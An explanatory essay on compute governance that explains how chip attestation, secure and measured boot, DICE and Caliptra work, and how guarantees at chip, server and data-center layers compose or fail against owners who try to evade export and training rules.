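# Composing trust across chip, server and data-center layers in compute governance

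## What are the layers of an AI data center, and what do regulators want them to prove?

Compute governance regulates the development of artificial intelligence through rules on computing hardware and how people use it. Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months, which makes hardware a convenient place to apply a rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating hardware: outsiders can detect training runs because they need buildings and a great deal of power, sellers can withhold advanced chips, and laws can set numerical thresholds because arithmetic operations are countable.

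Governments already regulate both AI chips and training compute. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But according to Ansari, the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical means of confirming the compute figures that developers report, and export controls assume that someone can tell where a chip went after it was sold.

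One answer is to get the evidence from the hardware, since modern chips can already sign statements about their own identity and software. But developers train leading models in buildings full of chips, and a signed statement from one part of a building is often only as trustworthy as the parts around it.

### From the die to the building

The first layer is a single accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic that neural networks need. The American company NVIDIA designs the best-known ones. The core of an accelerator is the die, a piece of silicon not much bigger than a postage stamp. The die in NVIDIA's H100, from 2022, holds 80 billion transistors. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it, and a packaging plant bonds it to stacks of fast memory. People usually call the finished package "the chip". NVIDIA also writes the firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and runs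 its basic functions.

A server holds several packages, often eight. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble servers from many suppliers' parts. The central processing units (CPUs), from Intel or AMD, run the operating system and pass work to the accelerators. The server also has network cards, storage and a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer used to power, monitor and update the server remotely. The buyer's staff normally hold the administrator passwords for the whole server.

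Servers are mounted in racks. In some recent NVIDIA designs, the rack is almost a single machine, with 72 accelerators on a shared high-speed network. Switches and optical cables connect racks into a cluster, which may use thousands of chips for one training run. Network engineers can enlarge, split or re-form a cluster by changing switch settings or moving cables, without having to tell any manufacturer.

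The next layer is the building, including its power supply, cooling, doors and guards. A cloud company may own everything from the servers to the walls, or it may rent the hall from a landlord. Its customers rent the computing, so the company that trains a model may own nothing on the site. NVIDIA, which decides nearly everything about the firmware on its chips, has almost no control over who enters the room where they run.

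### The claims a regulator might ask for

The most basic claim is that a chip is genuine. In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office set up a fictitious company and asked online vendors for military-grade parts, using part numbers that matched no real component. *The Die is Cast* (Levine, 2020) reports that the office received at least forty offers and obtained bogus parts from a handful of the vendors. A registry of AI chips is of little use if an owner can enter a counterfeit chip or a copied serial number undetected.

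A regulator may also want to know that the chip runs approved firmware, because a logging or licensing rule would probably be implemented there. To enforce export rules, the regulator would also want to know where the chip is. Another claim concerns the size of the cluster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that hardware could help verify how a cluster is configured and, if regulators had the authority, limit how many accelerators an owner may interconnect. The most ambitious claim is that a chip took no part in an unlicensed training run.

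These claims draw on different parts of the system.

| Claim | Chip | Server | Rack and cluster | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine | Secret key from the factory | – | – | Serial number, on inspection |
| It runs approved firmware | Start-up checks and hashes | CPU and BMC, which can deliver updates | – | Signs of tampering, on inspection |
| It is in a permitted place | Key that signs a reply | Network card that carries the reply | Network path | The address itself |
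| It belongs to a cluster of a given size | Identity of each chip | Number of chips on the board | Switches, cables and their settings | Power draw, head count of racks |
| It took no part in an unlicensed run | Log of activity | CPU and storage that hold the logged data | Which chips worked together | Training records, full inventory |

Only the top row is close to being a fact about the chip alone. The bottom row involves every layer and also requires information from outside the data center. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes showing that a forbidden training run did not happen partly by accounting for the runs that did. This only works if the regulator knows about every chip, so inspectors would also track chips through the supply chain from the few factories that make them.

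### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An inspector can therefore check that firmware is the approved version by comparing its hash with that of the approved version. An inspector can also keep the hash of a secret file without seeing the file, and later confirm that the file the owner produces is the same one.

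Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular device or company. If a chipmaker signs a certificate for each chip's key at the factory, someone who knows only the chipmaker's public key can recognize any of its chips. This works only as long as each chip's private key stays inside the chip, because anyone else who obtained the key could produce the same signatures.

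A root of trust is a component that everybody assumes behaves correctly, because nothing beneath it checks it. According to Ansari, the H100's root of trust rests on keys that NVIDIA fuses into the GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual name for its accelerators) at manufacture, and the start-up process verifies the signature on the firmware. A chip can also hash its firmware as it starts and record the hash, which engineers call a measurement.

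Attestation puts these pieces together:

1. A remote party sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs that number along with its measurements.
3. The remote party checks the signature and follows the certificate back to the chipmaker.
4. It compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes of known-good versions.

The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The reply is evidence of which device answered and what software it had loaded, but not of what the device has done since, unless the software keeps a log.

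Three roles recur in this literature. The attester is the device that provides the evidence, the verifier is the party that appraises it, and the relying party acts on the result. (Shavit uses "Verifier" more loosely, for the government or international body that wants the answer.) With today's products, a regulator would be a relying party rather than the verifier. For example, NVIDIA offers an optional monitoring service for its data-center chips, Fleet Intelligence, in which NVIDIA's own Remote Attestation Service appraises the GPUs' evidence. An export official who reads the result therefore relies on NVIDIA both as the maker of the chip and as the verifier of its evidence.

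A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data from the rest of the machine, including its administrator. In principle, a developer could run a safety test or count training operations inside one, then give a regulator a signed result without revealing the model. Ansari rates this use as still needing research and development before it works on AI accelerators to a regulator's standard.

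### When the owner is the adversary

Industry built most of these tools for ordinary cloud security. A bank that rents a server worries about outside intruders, other tenants on the same machine and perhaps a dishonest administrator. It does not usually worry that the cloud company will take the server apart. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) states that current TEEs depend on an honest manufacturer and on people with physical access choosing not to attack.

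That last assumption fails in governance, where the owner is the party under scrutiny and keeps the hardware in a private building for years. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), acknowledges that commercial versions of the technology do not typically defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, including an otherwise respectable company dodging a rule. Shavit goes furthest, wanting a system that holds up against government hacking groups.

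C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted NVIDIA chips were still reaching China through routes including university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites estimates that more than a million chips that NVIDIA had deliberately downgraded reached China through gray markets.

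The change of adversary also reverses an incentive that security engineers rely on heavily. A cloud company that learns of a flaw in its servers wants to fix it, but an owner who wants to escape a rule would rather keep the flaw and can put off the update that removes it. CNAS proposes a hardened security module that would block a chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and current, so the owner would have to update to keep using the chip.

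The security a mechanism needs also depends on how far the owner will go to defeat it. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", who will break the rule only if it can still look compliant. A missing report from such an owner is useful information, much like a refusal to open the books in a financial audit. A smuggler who never reports loses nothing by staying silent, unless the chip stops working without a license or somebody notices that a registered chip is missing. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings and argues that each needs different defenses. It is therefore hard to assess a claim that a mechanism is "secure" without knowing which setting it was designed for.

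### From Shavit's proposal to late 2026

Shavit's scheme shows how the layers can work together. At random moments, firmware on each chip copies the part of the neural network then in its memory, sends the copy to the server's CPU for storage, and records a hash. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate results. Inspectors later take a random sample of chips, read the hashes and ask the owner for the matching transcripts. They then check that the training described in each transcript would have produced the recorded weights, ideally without learning the owner's secrets.

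Why bother with visits, if chips can attest remotely? Because, as Shavit grants, an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation. Most such tampering leaves physical damage, though, and an inspector can look for damage. The sample can also be small. Let q be the probability that a randomly drawn chip carries an incriminating record. The chance that s independent draws all miss is (1 − q)^s, so to catch a run with probability p the inspectors need

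s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q), where q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT)).

Here H is the number of operations the run performs beyond the permitted threshold, a is the number of operations one chip can perform in a day, T is the length in days of both the run and the inspection period, C is the number of chips the owner has, and f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day. The fraction H / aTC is the share of the owner's chips that the run must occupy. The other factor is the chance that a chip used in the run took at least one snapshot.

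Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and the forbidden part of the run takes about 10^25 operations. Finishing that part in thirty days would take roughly 3,800 chips, about one in 26. With a snapshot every ten days on average, just over 60 inspections a month (771 a year, according to Shavit) would give a 90 percent chance of catching it. For a worldwide stock of ten million faster chips, the same approach would need about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

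Those numbers are encouraging, but they assume a complete list of chips and inspectors who can recognize a chip that has been tampered with. Shavit also acknowledges that there is no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network or, say, modeling the climate. Some chips would therefore need an exemption from logging, which the numbers don't account for. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the owner lets the regulator monitor.

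In January 2024 CNAS proposed giving the chip itself a larger role. Besides verification, it proposed operating licenses that a manufacturer or regulator would renew periodically, and a chip without one would not run. CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. It still wanted a way to track who owns the chips, with inspections where necessary. Ten days later the research organization RAND published a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues. According to the abstract in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, they analyzed two mechanisms for limiting the use of US-designed chips, along with the attacks each might face. As Ansari describes them, "Offline Licensing" cuts a GPU to 1 percent of its performance when its license expires, and "Fixed Set" lets a chip communicate at high speed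 only with a preauthorized group of other chips.

Later proposals differ on how much physical resistance to require. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), which introduced "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", calls for a check that no technically viable method, including sophisticated tampering, can bypass without permanently disabling the device. *Interim Report* (2024), by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, developed the idea for AI accelerators. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of security blocks across the die, each checking for authorization, because a quicker version in firmware might be defeated by a physical attack on a single point. Ansari thinks perfect tamper-proofing is the wrong standard and prefers tamper evidence, on the model of the IAEA. That seems the more realistic target for now, but it works only if someone is allowed into the building to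 check for broken seals.

As of December 2026, export controls, power metering, cloud companies' ability to cut off customers, and physical inspection are available, and none of them needs a new chip. Attestation is also on the market. NVIDIA announced on November 30 that it will require non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out GPU capacity, to use its Fleet Intelligence service. It said the service already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, which is about a tenth of the gray-market total that CSIS cites. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the service's records feed audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. daily.dev lists support for the cryptographic integrity check only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, two recent chip generations. The service also depends on a small program that runs on the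 server, which the owner administers. The owner can't forge a chip's signature merely by running the server, but can switch the program off.

Some mechanisms have worked in trials but have not been tested against determined opponents. Ansari reports that software that detects AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals has reached 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work. Software-based location checks are close to practical use but also unproven against spoofing at scale.

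Enforcement inside the chip is mostly still at the proposal stage, although it has commercial precedents. NVIDIA once used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs, and Intel has sold processor features that customers unlock with a license. But *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) describes the enforcement proposals as largely policy ideas, not designs that engineers could build. On-chip counting of training operations and cryptographic proof of training are also at the research stage.

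Congress may soon require exported AI chips to carry a "chip security mechanism" under the Chip Security Act. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) counts the act among three chip-security bills that lawmakers were considering for the annual defense bill. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the defense bill, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, though Congress has not yet passed it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and defines the mechanism broadly, accepting software, firmware, hardware or physical measures. Periodic on-site audits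 would count, so Commerce could satisfy the law by sending people to count chips, without any attestation.

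## When does a guarantee at one layer depend on another?

A count of the chips in a building and a signed list of their firmware prove different things, and each rests on assumptions that a regulator has to know before combining them. Computer scientists call the problem of working out what a whole system guarantees from what its parts guarantee "composition". Much of the theory dates from the 1980s and 1990s and concerns ordinary programs and military computers, but it applies to data centers with little change.

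The simplest case has two steps. Suppose a chip's activity log is accurate if the chip runs approved firmware, and the chip runs approved firmware if its start-up code is sound. Together, these statements show only that the log is accurate if the start-up code is sound, so somebody still has to establish by other means that the code is sound. If the code turns out to be faulty, the log may still be accurate, but the regulator has lost the reason for believing it.

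For the log to be accurate, approved firmware must also have run during the whole period the log covers. Sound start-up code shows only that the chip loaded approved firmware when it last started. If somebody altered the firmware after that, the log could be false. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) gives the standard rule that, when two programs run one after the other, what the first establishes must imply what the second needs. In a data center, the two programs may come from different companies, and it may be nobody's job to check that they satisfy this rule.

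### What lies beneath and what lies beside

Some guarantees depend on the layers below them. A chip's firmware depends on the code that loaded it, the circuits that execute it and a steady power supply. A fault in any of these can corrupt everything above it, including any tests that upper layers run to detect faults. Abadi and Lamport mention a circuit designed to receive a 0 or a 1 on an input wire. If it receives a voltage halfway between, it may behave bizarrely without violating any guarantee its designer made.

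A guarantee can depend on a lower layer, but it can also depend on a peer device, a clock, a network path or the verifier's database. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (2023) describes one example of dependence on a lower layer and one of dependence on a peer. In a layered device, permanent memory measures the bootloader, which measures the core of the operating system before starting it. In a composite device, such as a large router with several slots, each slot produces evidence about itself, but only the main slot can communicate with the verifier, so the other slots' evidence has to pass through it.

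Engineers can sometimes exchange one dependency for another. According to the IETF, many TEEs can read only a clock outside the protected area, which they can't trust. A verifier can avoid relying on that clock by sending the chip a random number and timing the reply with its own clock. But the chip then needs a network path to receive the number, and the verifier learns only that the chip signed its evidence after the number was created, not when the chip collected it. The check also depends on the verifier's own records, since a sound chip will fail if the list of approved hashes is out of date.

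*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) acknowledges that hardware attestation changes what has to be trusted but doesn't remove the need for trust. Anyone who relies on it has to trust things that are mostly outside the data center: the vendor's endorsements, the verifier's independence, and the handling of keys and supply chains.

### The integrity chain and its base

Downward dependence has a compact formula. Arbaugh, Farber and Smith (1997), in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, designed AEGIS, a start-up process for ordinary PCs in which each level checks the next before handing over control. They wrote the ideal version as

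I(0) = True

I(i+1) = I(i) AND V(i)(L(i+1)), for i from 0 to 4.

L(i) is the code at level i. Level 0 is a small piece of trusted code and the signatures and certificates it needs. Level 1 is the rest of the BIOS, the PC's built-in start-up firmware. The expansion cards, the boot block, the operating system and the user's programs follow. I(i) is true if level i has integrity. V(i) is the check that level i performs, which hashes the code at the next level and returns "true" if the result matches a stored signature.

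Written out as far as level 3, the formula becomes

I(3) = True AND V(0)(L(1)) AND V(1)(L(2)) AND V(2)(L(3)).

Every term is the result of a test except the first, which the designers assume. AEGIS runs a checksum over level 0 to catch memory that has failed by accident, but this can't reliably detect tampering. The code that computes the checksum is part of level 0, so anyone who replaced that level could supply a version that always passes. Adding a new level underneath would only create a new base to assume. The recursion can make the assumed part very small, which is worth doing, but it can't remove it, so every such chain ends in a root of trust.

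AEGIS relied on the assumption that the adversary is unable or unwilling to replace the motherboard or BIOS. That was reasonable for an office PC in 1997, but it is much less reasonable in compute governance, where the adversary owns the machine. Support for I(0), the integrity of the lowest level, then has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from keys fused into the chip at the factory or from inspectors who look for tampering. The guarantee at the chip's lowest level may therefore depend on who can enter the building.

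The formula also doesn't cover the quality of the code. V(i) shows only that the next level's code is what somebody signed. Signed code with a security flaw still passes, and it may then fail to check the level above it properly.

Real PCs did not fit the ideal chain even then. Control returned to the BIOS after each expansion card had run, so Arbaugh and his colleagues had level 1 check all n cards and then the boot block. In their revised formula, I(2) is true only if all n cards pass. AEGIS also tries to repair a level that fails its check, which requires a trusted source of replacement code, either on a card inside the machine or on another computer. The boot process may therefore depend on that source as well as on the levels below.

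A guarantee's trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Including a component in that base doesn't make it trustworthy. Arbaugh and his colleagues complained that designers often included the whole start-up process and then stopped worrying about it, which gave users a false sense of security.

### Assumptions that run in a circle

Sideways dependence needs another method, because two devices may depend on each other. Programmers met this problem when programs began to run in parallel and share memory, so one program could change a value another was using. In *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983), Jones proposed adding two statements to each program's specification. A rely-condition states what the designer may assume about interference from other programs, and a guarantee-condition limits the interference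 the program itself may cause. Different teams can then build the programs separately if each program's guarantee covers what the others rely on.

Abadi and Lamport developed a general theory of such specifications, which have the form "if the environment satisfies E, the system guarantees M". They stress that E is an assumption about the environment and does not constrain it. A keyboard designer may assume that nobody presses two keys at once, but can't prevent it. Formally, a system meets its specification whenever M is true or E is false. A chip can therefore meet its specification while sending false reports, because the owner has broken the assumption. The same is true of a commercial TEE that assumes no physical attack, once the owner opens the case.

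Suppose one system guarantees M1 if M2 holds, and another guarantees M2 if M1 holds. Ordinary logic can't settle whether M1 and M2 both hold, because the two guarantees are also consistent with both being false. In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1995) use two tiny programs to show that the answer depends on what the systems promise. One program keeps copying d into c, and the other keeps copying c into d. Both values start at 0.

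Suppose each of two programs is guaranteed to always keep its value at 0, provided that the other always does. We can conclude that both values stay at 0, even though the reasoning is circular, because neither program can be the first to break its guarantee. The same reasoning fails if each program is guaranteed to *eventually* set its value to 1, provided that the other eventually does, because both guarantees hold even if both values stay at 0 forever.

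A safety property, such as "always 0", means that something bad never happens, and any breach occurs at a definite moment. A liveness property, such as "eventually 1", means that something good happens at some point. Abadi and Lamport proved that circular reasoning is valid when the assumptions are safety properties and some technical conditions hold.

Rules for chips include both safety and liveness properties. "The chip never runs without a valid license" is a safety property, while "the chip will report its location", with no deadline, is a liveness property. If the chip reports only after the server requests it, and the server sends a request only after the chip has reported, no report ever arrives, yet neither guarantee has been broken. A deadline helps because the guarantee is clearly broken if the deadline passes without a report. This is an argument for licenses that expire, although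 a chip that never switches on would also satisfy every safety rule.

Even for safety properties, the argument works only if the system starts in a correct state. If c and d had both started at 1, the programs would have kept copying the wrong value. An inspector who arrives years after installation can't assume a correct starting state. If the only reason to trust an accelerator is evidence from the server's management controller, and the only reason to trust the controller is evidence from the accelerator, their evidence will still be consistent if the owner has replaced both.

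A similar loop can form between a chip and a building. Inspectors may identify a chip by its signed identity, while the regulator trusts that identity only because inspectors found no tampering. To break the loop, the inspectors need another way to recognize the chip, such as a factory record of marks on its package.

### Secure parts that leak when connected

A combination can also fail when every part meets its specification and no assumption is false. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examines this problem in computers that handle both secret and ordinary messages. One strict standard, deducibility security, requires that a person who sees only the ordinary messages can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs. Two computers that each meet this standard can violate it once connected.

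*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley, McCullough and colleagues, 1996) gives an example with two machines. Machine A receives and sends secret messages for a while, then sends an ordinary "stop" message and announces whether the number of secret messages sent and received so far was odd or even. The announcement reveals nothing about the secret inputs, because A can change the answer by sending an extra secret message at any time. Machine B works the same way, except that it receives the stop message instead of sending it.

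If the machines are connected so that each one's secret outputs go to the other, and they exchange three secret messages, each machine counts three and announces "odd". If an outsider also sends one secret message to A, A counts four and announces "even" while B still announces "odd". Anyone who sees the announcements differ knows that at least one secret message came from outside. The extra messages that hid A's inputs no longer hide them, because B counts those messages too.

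Abadi and Lamport's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only properties that can be checked on each possible run of a system separately. Whether an observer can deduce a secret depends on which other runs would have looked the same to the observer, and connecting the machines eliminates some of those runs.

McCullough's remedy was a stricter standard, restrictiveness. Roughly, if two states of a machine look the same to the low-level observer, the machine must respond to equivalent inputs in ways that also look the same. Brackin and colleagues proved that two restrictive machines remain restrictive when connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that a related property, noninterference, is preserved when machines are connected without feedback. The odd-and-even example has feedback because messages travel both ways.

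These results concern secrecy, so they don't show that license or location checks fail in combination. They matter here because companies will want verification that doesn't expose their models. A power record and a network record might each be too coarse to reveal how a company trains its models but reveal it when combined, and testing each mechanism separately would miss that leak.

### The weakest link, and who picks it

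If a claim requires every link in a chain to hold, the claim is no more reliable than the worst link. It is usually less reliable. With ten necessary links, each 99 percent reliable, and failures that are independent of one another, the probability that the whole chain holds is

0.99^10 ≈ 0.904.

If a chain has ten links that each hold 99 percent of the time and fail independently, about 956 of every 10,000 chips would have at least one broken link. Without independence, the probability that the whole chain holds could be anywhere from 90 percent, if no two links ever fail together, to 99 percent, if all ten always fail together.

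Strengthening an already strong link achieves little when another link is weak. If nine links each hold 99.9 percent of the time and a tenth holds 80 percent of the time, the whole chain holds about 79 percent of the time. Making the nine perfect would raise that only to 80 percent.

This arithmetic suits accidents, such as memory cells wearing out, but it can badly mislead when somebody wants the chain to fail. Bier and Abhichandani (2012), in *Optimal Allocation of Resources for Defense of Simple Series and Parallel Systems*, argue that an intelligent and adaptable adversary turns risk management into a game theory problem, in which the defender must choose the best defense against the best attack. *Individual versus overarching protection against strategic attacks* (2012) notes that an attacker has to destroy only one element of a series system, but every element of a parallel one. A chain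 of necessary links is a series system, so the attacker will choose the easiest link to break.

The percentages are also ambiguous. "99 percent" might mean that one chip in a hundred has a defect. An owner who wants to cheat would look for the defective chips and do the forbidden work on those. Or it might mean that engineers are 99 percent sure that a design has no exploitable flaw. If they are wrong, every chip of that design has the flaw. With ten such links, the regulator faces roughly a 10 percent chance that all 10,000 chips are untrustworthy. The expected number of untrustworthy chips is still 956, but the actual number would be either zero or 10,000.

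It helps to estimate what each link would cost to defeat. Suppose, with invented figures, that extracting a chip's private key costs $10 million, getting unapproved firmware past the check costs $1 million, and faking the chip's location costs $50,000. An attacker could then spend $50,000 to fake a claim that requires all three links, because defeating the cheapest one is enough. Doubling the cost of extracting the key would not raise that figure.

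### A dependency tree for one claim

Consider the claim "this licensed chip is running approved firmware in building X". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists verifying the approximate location of chips among the possible uses of a tamper-proof security system on AI chips. Naming one building is more demanding, so suppose that the verifier asks for both a network location check and an inspector's record, and answers "yes" only if they agree. The regulator can rely on that "yes" if all four main branches of this tree hold:

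- The chip has a license. This requires ALL of:
  - its private key has never left the chip;
  - the chipmaker has certified only genuine chips;
  - the license register is current and lists the right key.
- The chip is running approved firmware. This requires ALL of:
  - its first start-up code is sound, which is the I(0) of its chain;
  - every later level passed a sound check;
  - the verifier's list of approved hashes is correct;
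  - nobody has changed the firmware since the chip measured it.
- The chip is in building X. This requires AT LEAST ONE of:
  - a sound network check, which needs reference servers in known places, accurate timing AND a reply that came from the chip itself;
  - a sound inspection, which needs an inspector who identified the right chip AND no movement of the chip since.
- The findings about license, firmware and location all concern the same chip at the same time.

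Most of these conditions concern things outside the chip, such as a register, a list, a network or an inspector.

The location branch is the only one with an OR, meaning that its guarantee holds if either the network check or the inspection report is sound. The OR exists only because the verifier demands both, so an owner would have to fake both. If the verifier accepted either one, which sounds generous to honest owners, a dishonest owner could fake whichever was easier. The OR would then become an AND, and the regulator could rely on a "yes" only if both methods were sound.

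In this invented example, faking the network check costs $50,000 and faking the inspection costs another $200,000. Defeating the location branch therefore costs $250,000 if the verifier requires both checks, but $50,000 if either is enough. The $250,000 figure assumes that the two checks share no weakness. If the inspector identifies the chip by having it sign a message, one stolen key could defeat both.

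The last branch, which engineers call binding, is easy to forget. The IETF requires a secure association between evidence and the environment it describes, so that nobody can trick the verifier into accepting evidence from a different and perhaps more trustworthy environment. The regulator needs proof that the same chip is licensed, runs approved firmware and is in building X. Separate proofs that some chip meets each condition are much weaker, because an owner could supply them with three different chips even if no chip met all three conditions.

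## How does a single chip prove what firmware it is running?

The claim that a chip runs approved firmware depends on a chain of checks that begins when the chip powers on. Like the AEGIS chain, it starts from a base, I(0), that is assumed to be sound. On a modern chip, the base is usually a small program that the factory fixes in the silicon, plus a secret number. Everything the chip later signs about its firmware depends on both.

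### From power-on to a signed report

When a chip starts, its processor runs code from read-only memory. This code is part of the circuit layout, so nobody can rewrite it after manufacture. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* classifies this code as hardware and uses "firmware" and "software" only for code that can change.

DICE, short for Device Identifier Composition Engine, is a widely used scheme for what the first code should do. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), from an industry standards body, gives each chip a unique device secret, which normally only the DICE code can read. At every start:

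1. The DICE code hashes the next program, typically a bootloader.
2. It combines that hash with the device secret to make a new secret number, the compound device identifier (CDI).
3. It erases the device secret from working memory and blocks access to it until the next reset.
4. It passes the CDI to the next program and lets that program run.

One permitted formula for step 2 is

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC)).

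UDS is the unique device secret, FMC is the "first measured code" (the program from step 1), and H is a hash function. HMAC is a keyed hash, so its output depends on a secret key as well as the message. Someone who learns the CDI and has a copy of the program still can't work out the device secret.

Suppose chip 1 has the secret S₁, chip 2 has the secret S₂, and the firmware exists in versions A and B. Then

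- chip 1 running A gets HMAC(S₁, H(A));
- chip 1 running B gets HMAC(S₁, H(B));
- chip 2 running A gets HMAC(S₂, H(A)).

These are three unrelated numbers. Even a one-character difference between versions A and B changes the CDI completely. Version A gets the same CDI every time it starts on chip 1, so the chip doesn't need to store it.

A program can derive a pair of signing keys from its CDI. The layer below it signs a certificate containing the new public key and the program's hash. That layer has its own certificate, and the chain leads back to one the manufacturer signed at the factory. Each program can sign a certificate for the next in the same way.

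If the chip signed a list of hashes with one permanent key, altered firmware with access to that key could sign a false list. DICE prevents this by deriving different keys for each firmware version. Altered firmware can present its own certificate, but this contains its own hash, which the verifier won't find on the approved list. It can also present an old certificate for the approved version, since certificates aren't secret, but it would then have to sign with the approved version's private key. It can't compute that key because it received a different CDI.

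The signature covers the verifier's fresh random number, or nonce, so the owner can't replay an old reply. But the hashes still date from when the chip last started. If that was in March, a reply to a September challenge is evidence only of what the chip loaded in March, and more frequent challenges would not change that.

The scheme also complicates ordinary maintenance. A security patch changes the CDI just as malware does, so the verifier has to add the new hash to its list, and the manufacturer may have to certify the chip's new identity. If a chip leaks the CDI of approved firmware, someone else may be able to impersonate the chip. The Trusted Computing Group suggests updating the firmware, which produces a new CDI. A regulator would also have to remove the old version from the approved list, or the leaked CDI could still be used for impersonation.

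The standard lets a manufacturer either make the DICE code permanent or update it through a secure process. The DICE code doesn't measure itself, so an update normally leaves the CDI unchanged, and the chip's reports look the same before and after. If the manufacturer can update the code, I(0) includes the update process, and the regulator has to trust that process for as long as the chip is in use.

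### Refusing code and recording it

In secure boot, each program checks the signature on the next one and starts it only if the check passes. In measured boot, each program hashes the next one, records the hash and starts it regardless. DICE, a form of measured boot, doesn't stop malware from running, but the malware can't use the approved version's key. Many chips combine the two methods.

Measured boot may be enough when a regulator can ask a question, such as whether a chip loaded firmware version 5, and act on the answer. A log of training activity also needs measured boot, because the log is useful only if approved firmware wrote it. For a location check, the verifier would want to know which firmware can use the chip's key.

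Secure boot is necessary for any rule that must hold even when no verifier is challenging the chip. Expiring licenses and limits on which chips may connect both rely on firmware to block certain operations, and an owner who could load different firmware would choose a version that doesn't block them. The difference between secure boot and measured boot matters most for smuggled chips. Their new owners can ignore every challenge, which makes measured boot useless, but secure boot still restricts what firmware the chips will run. Proving that a chip is genuine requires neither method, only a factory key that has stayed secret.

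Secure boot accepts any firmware with a valid signature, which is why a stolen signing key is so damaging. It also accepts an old version with a known flaw unless the chip separately blocks old versions. Measured boot can distinguish two signed versions, so a regulator could require the newer one. I expect a regulator to want both secure boot and measured boot for most compute governance proposals.

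### Caliptra, an open root of trust

In 2022, Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA established Caliptra, a design for a small security block that chipmakers can build into data-center chips, including CPUs and accelerators. The design and its firmware are public. Microsoft's announcement *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) reports that the complete block has about 1.64 million logic gates, which is tiny compared with an accelerator's tens of billions of transistors. It also reports that independent firms check the design mathematically, a process called formal verification.

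CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification from the open-source hardware group that hosts the project, builds on DICE with a longer chain of certificates:

- The manufacturer certifies a permanent identity key, which comes from the device secret.
- The permanent key certifies a second identity key, which the owner can renew by writing new random values into one-time fuses. There is room for two.
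- The second identity key certifies the key of Caliptra's first firmware.
- The first firmware certifies the key of the runtime firmware, which operates while the chip is in use.
- The runtime firmware certifies the key that signs the nonce.

The certificates also record whether debugging access was locked and whether the protection against old firmware was disabled. Unlocking Caliptra for debugging replaces the device secret with a well-known dummy value, so a chip in that state can't sign under its normal identity.

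Caliptra measures its own firmware directly, but its information about the rest of the chip depends on how the chipmaker uses it. In "passive" mode, the surrounding chip's start-up code hashes the next program to run and sends Caliptra the hash, and each later program does the same for the one after it. Caliptra stores these hashes but checks signatures only on its own firmware. A license check in an accelerator's main firmware would therefore depend on the accelerator's own secure boot. In the newer "subsystem" mode, Caliptra also authorizes the surrounding chip's firmware before it runs.

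The specification's threat table includes manipulated measurements sent by the surrounding chip but lists no countermeasure for them. Caliptra's signature on a hash of accelerator firmware shows only that other code on the chip submitted that hash. Trusting the hash requires separate evidence that this code was sound.

Caliptra also keeps a history, because data centers like to update firmware without restarting. Suppose one chip moves from version A to B to C, another moves directly from A to C, and engineers then find a serious flaw in B. A record of only the first and current versions would not distinguish the two chips. Caliptra therefore keeps a running hash. If r is the starting value, the two histories give

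H(H(H(r, A), B), C) and H(H(r, A), C).

The owner can store the detailed log anywhere, since a verifier can recompute the running hash from the log and notice a missing entry. Version B can't erase its own entry, because the register accepts only additions. But a full restart clears the register, so an owner could run B for a month, restart with C and present a history that doesn't include B.

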